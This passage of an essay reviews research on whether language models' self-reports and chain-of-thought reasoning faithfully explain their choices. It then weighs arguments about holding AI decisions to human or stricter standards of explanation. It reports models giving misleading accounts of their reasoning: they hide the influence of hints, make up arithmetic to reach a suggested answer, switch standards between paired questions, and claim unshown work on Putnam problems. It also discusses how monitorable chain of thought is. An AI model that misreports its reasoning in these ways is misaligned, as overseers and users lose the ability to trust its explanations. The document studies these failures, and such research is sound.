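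The favourable result has an advantage over similar evidence from people. A recruiter who says she values experience and later picks the most experienced applicant may be trying to stay consistent with what she said. The models answered each new question separately, with no record of the explanation they had given, so any match between their explanations and their other choices must come from something the two had in common rather than from a commitment to the earlier explanation.

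### Reports that change when behaviour changes

Training a model to explain itself can change how it behaves. A model that learned to describe its old behaviour might therefore keep giving that description after it had become false. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that this need not happen. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from an older generation.

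In one of their tasks, the model judged whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly. A prompt framed the story in either the first or the third person, since models tend to judge more leniently when the user presents the story as their own. The researchers trained the model to say how its verdict would change without that framing, using correct answers based on its original behaviour. They also penalised it for departing too far from that behaviour, but some of its verdicts changed anyway.

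When the old and new behaviour called for different answers, the model's report matched its new behaviour 82% of the time, even though all its training examples described the old behaviour. The figure was 79% in a task with suggested answers and 63% in one about refusing requests. The effect also appeared when the training answers came from a different model, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. It disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty and let the model's behaviour drift further.

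In the task with suggested answers, Guo and colleagues also copied internal values from one run of the model into another and measured how much this shifted the answer and the report. The two shifts correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and at 0.53 in the model trained without it. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty used much of the same internal processing for the answer and the report.

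These models answered the kind of question that Nisbett and Wilson asked students who had read about the messy crib, which was how they would have responded without that passage. The students could not read the scene afresh, but the researchers could check a model's report by removing the framing and running the model again. However, each model learned to answer one narrow kind of question in a fixed form, which differs from giving an unprompted reason for a choice.

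Atkinson and colleagues returned to the Macbeth and condo example with open models, which they could inspect. They call a self-report *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes, and they reserve "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded. They note that a model could instead be a "correct confabulator", whose self-reports are accurate but not grounded, like a recruiter who gives the true reason by luck.

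They trained Qwen3-32B only on characters' choices, never on reports. Partway through training, its choices already correlated 0.82 with the random preferences, but the weights it reported correlated only 0.25 with the weights fitted to its choices. After more of the same training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The smaller models given the same training did not learn to report their weights accurately, and two of them ended up with reports that were negatively correlated with their choices.

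The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each with one that reported accurately and one that did not. They estimated which parts of each model mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap between the two sets of parts averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 is a perfect match. We would expect this difference if accurate reports drew on the learned preferences themselves.

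But the accurate models all came from a later stage of training than the inaccurate ones, so some other effect of the extra training may have contributed to the difference. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the method can tell the groups apart but can't reliably classify an individual model. Even so, it provides better evidence of introspection than accuracy alone, and it has no equivalent in the human studies, where researchers could compare only people's choices and words.

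### Reports that follow a description

Other self-reports seem to depend on how a situation is described. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models the impossible task of submitting data to a program that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, the models rated their own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). The study is another single-author preprint, and its models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, are no longer the latest.

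The models could also use a tool that supposedly reset their "internal processing state" but did not affect the task. After they used it, their distress ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool described as a neutral status check produced smaller falls. The effect persisted in two of the four models even when they were told that the soothing language was cosmetic and that ratings should reflect progress on the task.

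Szeider argues that a faithful report should stay the same when only the wording around it changes, but acknowledges that this is too strict if the wording changes the state being reported. A patient who feels better after taking a sugar pill isn't misreporting how she feels, even though her illness is no better. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how well the task was going, but may or may not have been accurate about the model's internal state.

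These reports were also made during a task and were not reasons for a finished choice. They are relevant because a description from the experimenter changed what the models reported about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do something similar when they blame a noise for spoiling a film because noises are the sort of thing that spoils films.

### Copying, rerunning and training

People also learn to give reasons by listening to others, but they can compare what they hear with their own choices. A model that imitates recruiters' explanations has no such check, so the same explanation may deserve different amounts of trust depending on whether a person or a model gives it.

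Being able to rerun a model makes up for some of this. The company can give its hiring model the same two files a thousand times, reverse their order, delete a job from one of them, and see how often the answer changes. If the model picks whichever applicant is listed first, the company can see that without relying on the model's explanation. The company can't test the recruiter this way because she would remember the files after the first attempt, and her colleague could never repeat the original choice.

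The company could also fit weights to these thousands of answers and train the model to report those weights. The company would already know the weights for the choices it had tested, so the reports would be useful only if the training carried over to new choices. Plunkett and colleagues found that it did carry over to new characters and products, but they tested only choices that involved weighing attributes. Their questions also listed every attribute for the model to rate, so their results don't show that a model trained this way would mention, without being asked, that the order of the files had decided its choice.

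## Is reasoning written before the answer like thinking aloud?

Suppose the company changes its prompt so that the hiring model must compare the two files in writing before naming anyone. The output now starts with sentences such as "The first applicant has six years in payroll" and ends with a name. It looks like a transcript of the recruiter thinking aloud, which Ericsson and Simon considered the best evidence of how someone reaches an answer.

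Researchers trusted thinking aloud because speaking mostly leaves thinking unchanged, so people's words report their reasoning but aren't needed for it. Language models often do much better on problems with several steps if they write the steps out, because each word they write becomes input for the words that follow. Their text is more like the working someone does on paper when she multiplies 17 by 45. If she writes down 315 for 7 × 45 and uses it later, that note is both a record of her calculation and part of it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends thinking of the text more as a scratchpad and less as a narrative about the model's reasoning.

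But a model can benefit from writing without relying on what the words mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers added meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, and models then solved problems they had previously failed. Each extra dot gives the model another round of calculation before it has to answer. So even if the hiring model chooses better when it writes a comparison first, the company doesn't know whether the content of the comparison influenced the choice.

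### Cutting the text short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning written before them. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence in turn and checked what the model would answer at that point.

Suppose the hiring model writes four sentences of reasoning and then picks the first applicant. The company reruns it with none of those sentences, then with only the first one, two and three. If the model picks the second applicant with no sentences or one, and the first applicant with two or three, the second sentence probably changed its choice. If it picks the first applicant every time, the reasoning didn't affect the choice, and Lanham and colleagues would take this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

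They add that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. The model might have compared the applicants' experience while processing the files and then written out the same comparison.

A model can also score badly on this test because it is good at the task. Lanham and colleagues found that dependence on the written reasoning first rose and then fell as models in one family got larger. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines that result. As its title suggests, a larger model may ignore the written steps because it can get the answer without them.

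### Planting a mistake

Another test keeps the text but changes part of it. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in stages. For 111 + 435, it adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed a digit, such as by turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the model's next sum was 641 or 541.

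On average across the steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the total from the previous step, it copied an altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original. Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half these cases the model had already determined its answer independently of the text. But the model could also have recalculated the total, because the question was still in its input.

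The researchers then let the model continue writing after the planted mistake. They labelled 60 of the continuations by hand and had another model label all 3,072.

| What GPT-OSS-20B did next | Labelled by hand | Labelled by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the mistake and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the mistake through to its final answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right total | 10.0% | 15.7% |
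| Reasoned with the mistake but gave the right total anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Kang and colleagues count the first two patterns as reasoning and the last two as justification. They concede that the corrections are ambiguous, since the model may have had the right total all along and corrected the step only because it led to a different one.

A planted mistake can also change the process it is supposed to test. An accountant who relies on her notes will stop relying on them when she finds an obviously wrong figure. Someone who saw only that she ignored the wrong figure might conclude that she never used her notes.

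Kang and colleagues found signs of something similar in the model, which processes each word through a series of stages called layers. The model mostly followed a changed number when they altered it only in the middle layers, but mostly gave the original sum when they altered it in earlier or later layers. They suggest that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies and that the model relies less on a number that fails the check. If so, a model that ignores a planted mistake may still depend on its own text when nobody has tampered with it.

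### Planting a hint

The hint test measures explanatory faithfulness. Researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint, such as a note that the answer is C. They then take the cases where the hint changed the answer to C and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023, in which the hint was a pattern. They arranged the options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the next question too, without ever mentioning the pattern in their explanations, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

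Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before answering. In 2025 Anthropic gave such models explicit hints. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one example, a trigonometry problem came with the hint "the answer is 4", and the model made up arithmetic that ended in 4.

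Other researchers found higher figures for DeepSeek-R1. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans found that reasoning models mention such influences more often than ordinary models do. Barez and colleagues give Chua and Evans's figures as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that its hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, its definition of an acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. We can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless we know what the hints were and what counted as acknowledging them. Even in the study with the highest figure, DeepSeek-R1 did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the influenced answers.

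*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), whose title responds to Barez and colleagues, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right for causal faithfulness, because a hint might lead a model to try a line of reasoning that it then depends on. Ericsson and Simon likewise held that gaps in a think-aloud protocol don't discredit what it contains.

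Omissions may matter most when judging whether written reasoning faithfully explains a model's choice. If the prompt mentions that the hiring manager used to work with the first of two applicants, and this changes the model's choice, a written comparison that discusses only payroll experience will mislead the company about why the second applicant lost.

### The same answer to opposite questions

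Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They asked 15 models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" In each pair, the right answer was yes to one question and no to the other. Some models argued for yes both times, or for no both times.

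For example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered the first correctly 99% of the time and the second 37% of the time. Someone who read only one of the arguments could not tell that the model had switched standards.

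Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across similar questions, and its mistakes had to be in that direction. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the 4,834 pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs). All four models now have successors.

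The rates depend heavily on the questions. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous pairs. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, so ambiguity could fully explain the lowest rates. However, the strict criteria miss weaker biases.

It is also hard to prove that the models were rationalizing. The order of the names in a question might affect which facts a model recalls, such as when a film came out. The written reasoning would then be the model's real reasoning, based on a wrong date. Among models with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, the argument changed but the facts did not in a median of 18% of those pairs, which faulty recall can't explain. In a median of 52%, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect rationalization there too, though the evidence is weaker.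 The errors favoured one answer, and the researchers could partly detect the bias inside the model before it wrote anything.

More writing didn't always help. When the researchers let Claude 3.7 Sonnet think for up to 64,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) instead of 1,024, its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. Where it had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, it now made up reasons for a yes or a no.

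In a separate test on problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, models sometimes reached the right answer by claiming work they hadn't shown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example that failed and then stated a general result "after careful examination of the constraints". When the researchers showed it the same step in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid. The recruiter would do something similar if she claimed to have scored both files when she had only skimmed one. Arcuschin and colleagues expect such shortcuts to continue, because training that rewards right final answers doesn't reward correct steps.

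### Answers that form early

If researchers can detect an answer inside the model before the text reveals it, the rest of the text may be for show. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its chain of thought:

- A *probe*, a small program that they trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activity.
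- A forced answer, which they got by cutting the text short and asking the model to choose.
- A second model, which read the text so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mainly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. On graduate-level science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved at more similar rates. The researchers measured how much faster the probe improved than the reader. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning seems to have been for show even on the harder questions.

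*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison at every step, using nine open models and seven sets of problems. It checked whether the model had internally committed to the right answer and whether the text had stated it yet. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Most mismatches arose because the model kept writing after its internal answer had stabilised.

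Li and colleagues call these later steps "confabulated", by which they mean only that the steps came after the answer had stabilised. They counted a model as committed once it gave the right answer a probability above 0.3. That is low for a firm decision, although other thresholds gave similar results.

An early answer isn't enough to prove post-hoc rationalization. The recruiter may lean towards the first applicant after one page, and a colleague who knows her well may predict her choice from her expression. But if she would have switched had the second file been much stronger, her comparison was still a real check. Similarly, a probe shows that the model's internal activity contains information that predicts the answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information or that the answer can no longer change. Lanham and colleagues also point out that a description written after the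 answer can still be accurate.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* describes an internal signal that represents a model's estimate of how correct each option is. The researchers changed the models' early answers by shifting this signal towards a different option, and the models then wrote reasoning in favour of that option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common for multi-step mathematical questions.

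So an early answer can lead a model to write a justification for it. But this experiment supplied the answers, as Evans and Wason did when they gave people answers to explain in 1976, so it doesn't show how often models justify their own answers in this way.

Getting the same answer with and without reasoning is also poor evidence that the written reasoning is unfaithful. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), this mostly happened when models strongly favoured the answer from the start, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common when their initial preference was weak.

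### Fast and slow thinking in models

A model's early answer can be loosely compared to fast thinking, and its written text to slow thinking. On the dual-process theory that Evans and Stanovich prefer, a fast answer stands unless slow thinking overrides it. The closest equivalent in a model is when something it writes changes the answer it would have given without writing. Researchers can look for such cases by also having the model answer before it writes any reasoning, much as Valerie Thompson and colleagues asked people for an immediate answer and then let them reconsider. With a model, they can get the two answers in separate runs, so the first can't influence the second.

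Reasoning models also write sentences such as "Wait, hold on, is that correct?", which *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) classifies as the model reassessing what it just wrote. Boppana and colleagues found such sentences almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, which suggests that they reflect real uncertainty. But the shifts didn't reliably happen at the same point as the sentences, so a "wait" doesn't show that the model changed its answer there.

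A model can also raise a doubt and then fail to act on it. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), reasoning models received questions that lacked information needed to solve them. Most wrote early on that the question might be unsolvable, but they rarely declined to answer and instead kept going over the question and its definitions.

Reasoning sometimes leaves a bias unchanged. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, four models responded almost identically to valid and impossible statistics, whether or not they reasoned first. Extended reasoning doesn't always improve performance either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on tests of understanding other people's mental states, and on one test the ordinary models did better in every pairing. Dual-process theorists can accept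 these results, because they don't claim that slow thinking is always right.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to what makes thinking slow. Evans and Stanovich separate the two types of thinking by whether they need working memory, but a typical language model uses the same network for every word of its reasoning and its answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) even compares models' written reasoning to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast thinking. The text partly serves as working memory, since it holds intermediate results for later use, but it can hold far more than a person can keep in mind, and it doesn't fade.

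Models also lack a reliable equivalent of the trigger in De Neys's theory, in which people start deliberating when uncertain and stop when sure enough. DeepSeek-R1 wrote at length about questions whose answers the probe could predict almost at once. Boppana and colleagues ended the text once the probe's confidence was high enough, which shortened it by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

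Barez and colleagues treat dual-process theory as a possible design for models, in which a model drafts an answer quickly and a second process checks it step by step. They warn that a weak checker could approve a flawed chain of thought and make users trust that reasoning more.

### Does the text explain the answer?

Barez and colleagues argue that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliably understanding how a model reaches its outputs. They think many researchers assume otherwise. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

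Their argument relies partly on experiments such as the hint tests and partly on the parallel routes a model may take to an answer, as in their square-root example. Text is sequential, so it will usually describe only one route and leave out others that affected the answer.

This is a good reason to expect chains of thought to be incomplete, but an incomplete description can be accurate about the reasoning it does describe. Barez and colleagues allow that a text can leave out much of the calculation and still give insight into the model's reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist goes further in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which Arcuschin and colleagues summarise as arguing that other methods of explaining models have similar trouble with faithfulness and convey less.

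Barez and colleagues also discuss a stronger reply, which concerns tasks that a model can't do without writing. A model can carry out only so many calculation steps in a row before it produces its next word. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input, as a person does with long multiplication on paper. The text is then part of how the model got its answer, so reading it should reveal something about the process. DeepSeek-R1's results on the harder science questions fit this account. METR also reports experiments which suggest that chains of thought, even if they leave things out, contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

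Text that a model needs can still mislead readers, because a bias may affect which steps the model writes. Li and colleagues also found that writing tended to help most where the text least reliably showed when the answer formed. This is compatible with the reply, since a model may need its first ten steps and then write twenty more after settling on its answer. But someone who reads all thirty steps can't tell where the useful ones ended.

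The reply offers the company little reassurance about hiring. A model can probably choose between two short files without writing anything, and the company can check by asking it for only a name. If it makes the same choices with and without written reasoning, its reasons did not have to appear in the text, and the comparison of payroll experience may not have affected the choice.

Models also differ in which tasks require them to write out their reasoning. The more steps a model can complete between one word and the next, the fewer problems will require it to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that its newest released model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra uses a looped design, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra's own reasoning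 than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

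## Should models be held to the human standard or a higher one?

Suppose a rejected applicant complains, and the company can't show what decided the matter, either when the recruiter chose or when the model did. It lets the recruiter carry on, but stops using the model until someone can explain its inner workings. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, would call this a double standard. They argue against it roughly as follows:

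- Human decisions are opaque too, because people often don't know what moved them.
- We still accept a human decision if the person can justify it by saying what she believed and what she was trying to achieve.
- A system that takes over a person's decisions should meet the same standard of explanation as that person, unless there is a good reason to treat it differently.
- Automated decisions therefore need explanations of the same kind, and not an account of the system's inner workings.

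Zerilli and colleagues find that even judges' reasoning can be opaque. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until she finds one that supports it, and appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's impression of whether a witness was honest. When a judge states how much weight she gave each factor in deciding a criminal sentence, nobody can see how she arrived at those weights.

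Supporters of a higher standard include a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 called it unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks, which include language models.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, and they want regular performance checks wherever the stakes are high, as in parole decisions. But they think the standard should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine is deciding. They would probably accept a stricter standard for AI if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

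The case for holding people and machines to the same standard may rest on too pessimistic a view of how well people can explain their decisions. Morris and colleagues later found that people could report fairly accurately how much they had cared about each attribute of a home. This finding doesn't refute the case for a shared standard, but it raises that standard.

### Beliefs, designs and electrons

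Zerilli and colleagues take their idea of a good enough explanation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to explain and predict what something does. From the *physical stance*, we predict a chess computer's next move by calculating how electrons flow through its circuits. From the *design stance*, we work through its program instead. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the computer as a rational player that knows the rules and wants to win.

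The intentional stance is by far the easiest to use. Zerilli (2022) explains in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that a rational player with 20 or 30 legal moves will probably choose one of the best four, so we can rule out most of the others without knowing anything about the program. Dennett thinks we may attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way, without first finding something resembling a belief inside it.

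People usually explain their own decisions from the intentional stance too. When the recruiter cites "more relevant experience", she conveys a belief about the applicant and implies an aim, without describing what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think that a design-level account would usually give the listener too much detail. They prefer explanations such as telling a driver how much less she would have to drive at night to qualify for the cheapest insurance.

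In his later article, Zerilli argues that a brief explanation that lets us predict what a system will do is often enough for judging whether its decision was justified. In one case he cites, researchers found that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. The explanation "There's snow, so it's a wolf" is short, lets us predict the network's other answers, and immediately shows that the network's reason was bad.

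But an explanation can predict a decision without naming its cause. Zerilli describes a system that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. He admits that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but he would still value it if it predicted the system's scores. A causalist would call it false. A prisoner who wants to challenge his score may need to know whether the system used his race or only facts correlated with it, which he can't learn from accurate predictions alone.

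### When an explanation has to go deeper

Zerilli accepts that the intentional stance is sometimes not enough. An explanation at that level may fail to predict the system's behaviour, or we may know the system's reason but not know how to interpret it. For example, a medical system associated asthma with a better chance of recovering from pneumonia. Asthma doesn't protect against pneumonia, but doctors probably treat patients who have it more aggressively. Someone who knew only about the association might have sent these patients home.

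Malfunctions are another exception. Critics of Zerilli and colleagues point to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor fed the plane's automatic stability system a false reading, and the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and acted sensibly. To explain the crash, investigators had to know that the design relied on a single sensor.

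Zerilli treats malfunction mainly as a problem for the people who repair and improve systems, distinct from whether a decision was justified. But the two are hard to separate. Suppose a software fault deletes the second page of one applicant's file before it reaches the hiring model. The model chooses the other applicant, citing "more relevant experience", which is accurate given the text it received. The rejected applicant has still suffered an injustice, and nobody will discover it by studying the model's reason.

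The same could happen to the recruiter if the printer dropped a page. We also explain some human behaviour at the level of design, as when a doctor attributes involuntary swearing to a neurological condition. So malfunction doesn't by itself justify a double standard. The critics argue for one because design-level explanations are often available for machines but seldom for people, and because engineers can choose how a machine works, while nobody designed the recruiter's brain.

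The critics also doubt that the intentional stance works for every system. An image classifier may combine the values of many pixels into a quantity that corresponds to no belief we could put into words. A language model raises the opposite problem, because it can always state a reason, whatever produced its answer. We can apply Zerilli's own test to these reasons by checking how much they help us predict what the model does. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, the stated reasons improved the predictions, but most of the errors remained.

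### Two kinds of darkness

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill grants that AI systems may be at least as transparent as people. He objects that equal transparency doesn't make them equally safe to rely on, because what remains hidden in AI systems is different from what remains hidden in people.

Hill describes the hidden part of human decision-making as stable, much the same from person to person, and fairly safe. It evolved slowly, and we have long experience of what it leads people to do. By contrast, AI systems change fast, and developers train them on different data for different purposes. Hill cites the fear that an AI system might carry out its instructions in a disastrous way no human would consider. A less dramatic worry is that such systems will discriminate in new ways that people won't recognise because they are used to human prejudice.

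Hill's objection would also apply to some humans, so it isn't a prejudice against machines. Hill says that if new kinds of humans appeared whose hidden processes varied as much as those of models and might be as indifferent to our concerns, we shouldn't entrust decisions to them either.

The case for holding models to the human standard overlooks how much more we know about people. We accept a recruiter's three-word explanation of a hiring decision partly because we know a great deal about recruiters. We expect a familiar employer on a résumé to sway her, for example, so we can hide employers' names. A model might instead respond to the spacing of the text or to a rare surname, and a colleague reviewing its decision may never think to check for that.

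Hill may overstate how safe the human processes are. Familiar prejudices have done enormous harm, and people who share them have trouble noticing them. His argument also calls for evidence that a system is safe, and a better explanation is only one kind of evidence. A company might learn more from testing its model on 10,000 pairs of files than from reading the model's reasons for any one choice.

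### Reasons that bind whoever gives them

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) starts from McGeer's view that people who give reasons tend to hold themselves to those reasons afterwards, partly because others criticise them if they don't. A reason can therefore become a better guide to someone's later decisions, even if it didn't correctly explain the first one.

Peters contrasts this with a common arrangement in which one AI system makes the decision and a separate, simpler system explains it. The explaining system changes details of the case, observes how the decision changes, and lists the details that seem to matter. It has no influence on the deciding system. Suppose it cites age to explain a prediction that someone will reoffend, but the deciding system used ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. A parole officer who cited age could start to decide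 by age, but the AI system's explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices.

Some experimental evidence supports this contrast's claim about humans. In a study that Peters cites, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a policy statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own, and the change in their attitudes lasted a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the false rating. The study comes closer to testing McGeer's view than the experiments with faces did, because it links the change to giving reasons.

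Peters also infers that people usually live up to the reasons they give, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. That inference is weak. The director who favoured applicants like Tim in every tie never broke her own rule, so nobody would have accused her of inconsistency. People can also be inconsistent without anyone comparing their decisions.

Peters adds that an expert's hidden processes may have good origins. A doctor who learned a rule by studying the reasons for it may later apply it without thinking, and may even forget the reasons. But Peters acknowledges that people absorb stereotypes in the same way, so a practised intuition isn't trustworthy merely because it came from training.

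### Can a language model commit itself?

In 2022, Peters described AI systems in which he thought stated reasons did not affect later choices. A language model is different because the same network produces both the choice and the reason, and the reason stays in the conversation as input for whatever comes next. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model was less likely to change an answer it could still see. A stated reason might similarly affect the model's later choices.

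Peters also argued that such feedback would defeat the purpose of a complex system. If a simple explanation dictated every decision, the company could use the explanation instead of the system. This seems less of a problem for a language model, because the words "more relevant experience" can influence its next choice without replacing everything else it does with the files.

However, influence within a conversation isn't yet a commitment. To look for a commitment, researchers could have a model choose between applicants, then vary what the conversation contains after that choice, and estimate how much weight the model gives each attribute when it chooses between new applicants. The figures in this table are invented.

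| What the model receives before the new choices | Weight on experience |
|---|---|
| Its earlier choice, without a reason | 0.40 |
| Its earlier choice and its own reason, "more relevant experience" | 0.60 |
| Its earlier choice and the same reason, labelled as the company's | 0.60 |
| Nothing, because a new conversation has started | 0.40 |

With these results, the reason would have changed the model's choices, but only as an instruction would, because the effect didn't depend on whose reason it was and ended with the conversation. We would have better evidence of commitment if the model's own reason had more effect than the company's, if the effect survived a user's unsupported suggestion to favour something else, and if the model pointed out when it departed from the standard.

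To make the effect last, someone would have to save the reason and give it to the model again, or train the model on it. Guo and colleagues showed that training can make a model's reports follow changes in its behaviour, but a commitment also requires its behaviour to follow its reports. Even then, the developer might soon replace the model with one that had never given the reason.

The company can make the commitment instead. It can declare that experience is its standard, test each new version of the model against that standard, and answer to applicants when the model departs from it. Peters warns that people may trust a machine's reasons because they assume that whoever gives a reason will try to live up to it. The company's commitment would also reduce this danger.

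### One error, many companies

A recruiter may assess a few hundred people a year, but copies of one model could assess millions. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the decisions of some people, such as supreme court judges, can also affect millions, and that we should demand more of anyone whose decisions have such effects. On this view, a widely used hiring model should meet a higher standard than one recruiter because its decisions affect more people, not because it is a machine.

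Another problem is that copies of a model can all make the same mistake. Suppose ten companies each wrongly reject 20% of well-qualified applicants. If their recruiters' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same well-qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the companies instead use copies of a model that always makes the same mistakes, the chance is 20%, even though well-qualified applicants still receive two wrongful rejections on average.

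Real cases fall between these extremes. Recruiters share prejudices, and one model can give different answers because companies' prompts differ or because its choice of words is partly random. Shared mistakes are also easier to correct, since one good test could reveal the problem to all ten companies. The risk of shared mistakes is therefore a strong reason to test a model more thoroughly than any single recruiter, but a weaker reason to demand a longer explanation of each decision.

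### Privacy and inspection

People have a claim to privacy that limits how far anyone may investigate their decisions. The colleague can ask the recruiter about the files, but he can't demand her diary or a record of every thought she had about the applicants. A company that inspects its hiring model doesn't intrude on a person in this way, although the inspection may expose applicants' personal details or a developer's trade secrets.

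Models are also easier to examine than people, since the company can rerun them and researchers can alter their internal numerical values. If important decisions should be as transparent as we can reasonably make them, that alone is enough reason to expect more transparency from models.

A person can read every number in a model without understanding them. Zerilli calls a system *tractable* if we could in principle write out everything it computes, *intelligible* if an expert can inspect how it works, and *fathomable* if someone can grasp all of it at once. A short list of rules may be all three. A deep neural network is tractable, but he says it is neither intelligible nor fathomable. Recent tracing methods have made parts of some language models more intelligible than this suggests, such as how one model adds 36 and 59. But the rejected applicant would still learn nothing from a complete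 printout of the hiring model's values.

### What a stricter standard could cost

Some of the most accurate systems are among the hardest to explain. If a hospital replaced a system that missed 5 tumours in 1,000 scans with a more transparent one that missed 8, three more patients would have tumours missed. Zerilli and colleagues fear that the House of Lords committee's approach would lead to this sort of result. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. Peters notes that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks systems that people can interpret directly are not always less accurate.

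A stricter demand for reasons could also make a model's explanations more persuasive without making them more faithful. If developers reward explanations that readers find satisfying, they reward plausibility, and a smooth explanation citing a candidate's payroll experience may score better than an honest report that the model favored the first name on the list.

People can be satisfied by explanations that tell them almost nothing. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which someone asked people queuing for a photocopier to let them go first. "May I use the Xerox machine, because I have to make copies?" worked better than the same request without the reason, although everyone in the queue had to make copies. The stakes were much lower than in a rejected job application, but the result suggests that how readily people accept an explanation may be a poor measure of its quality.

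Tests of behaviour, such as swapping the order of the files, avoid much of this danger because good writing can't hide the result. A higher standard is therefore safer and easier to defend if it requires more evidence about how the model decides, rather than only fuller reasons.

### Why people ask less of people

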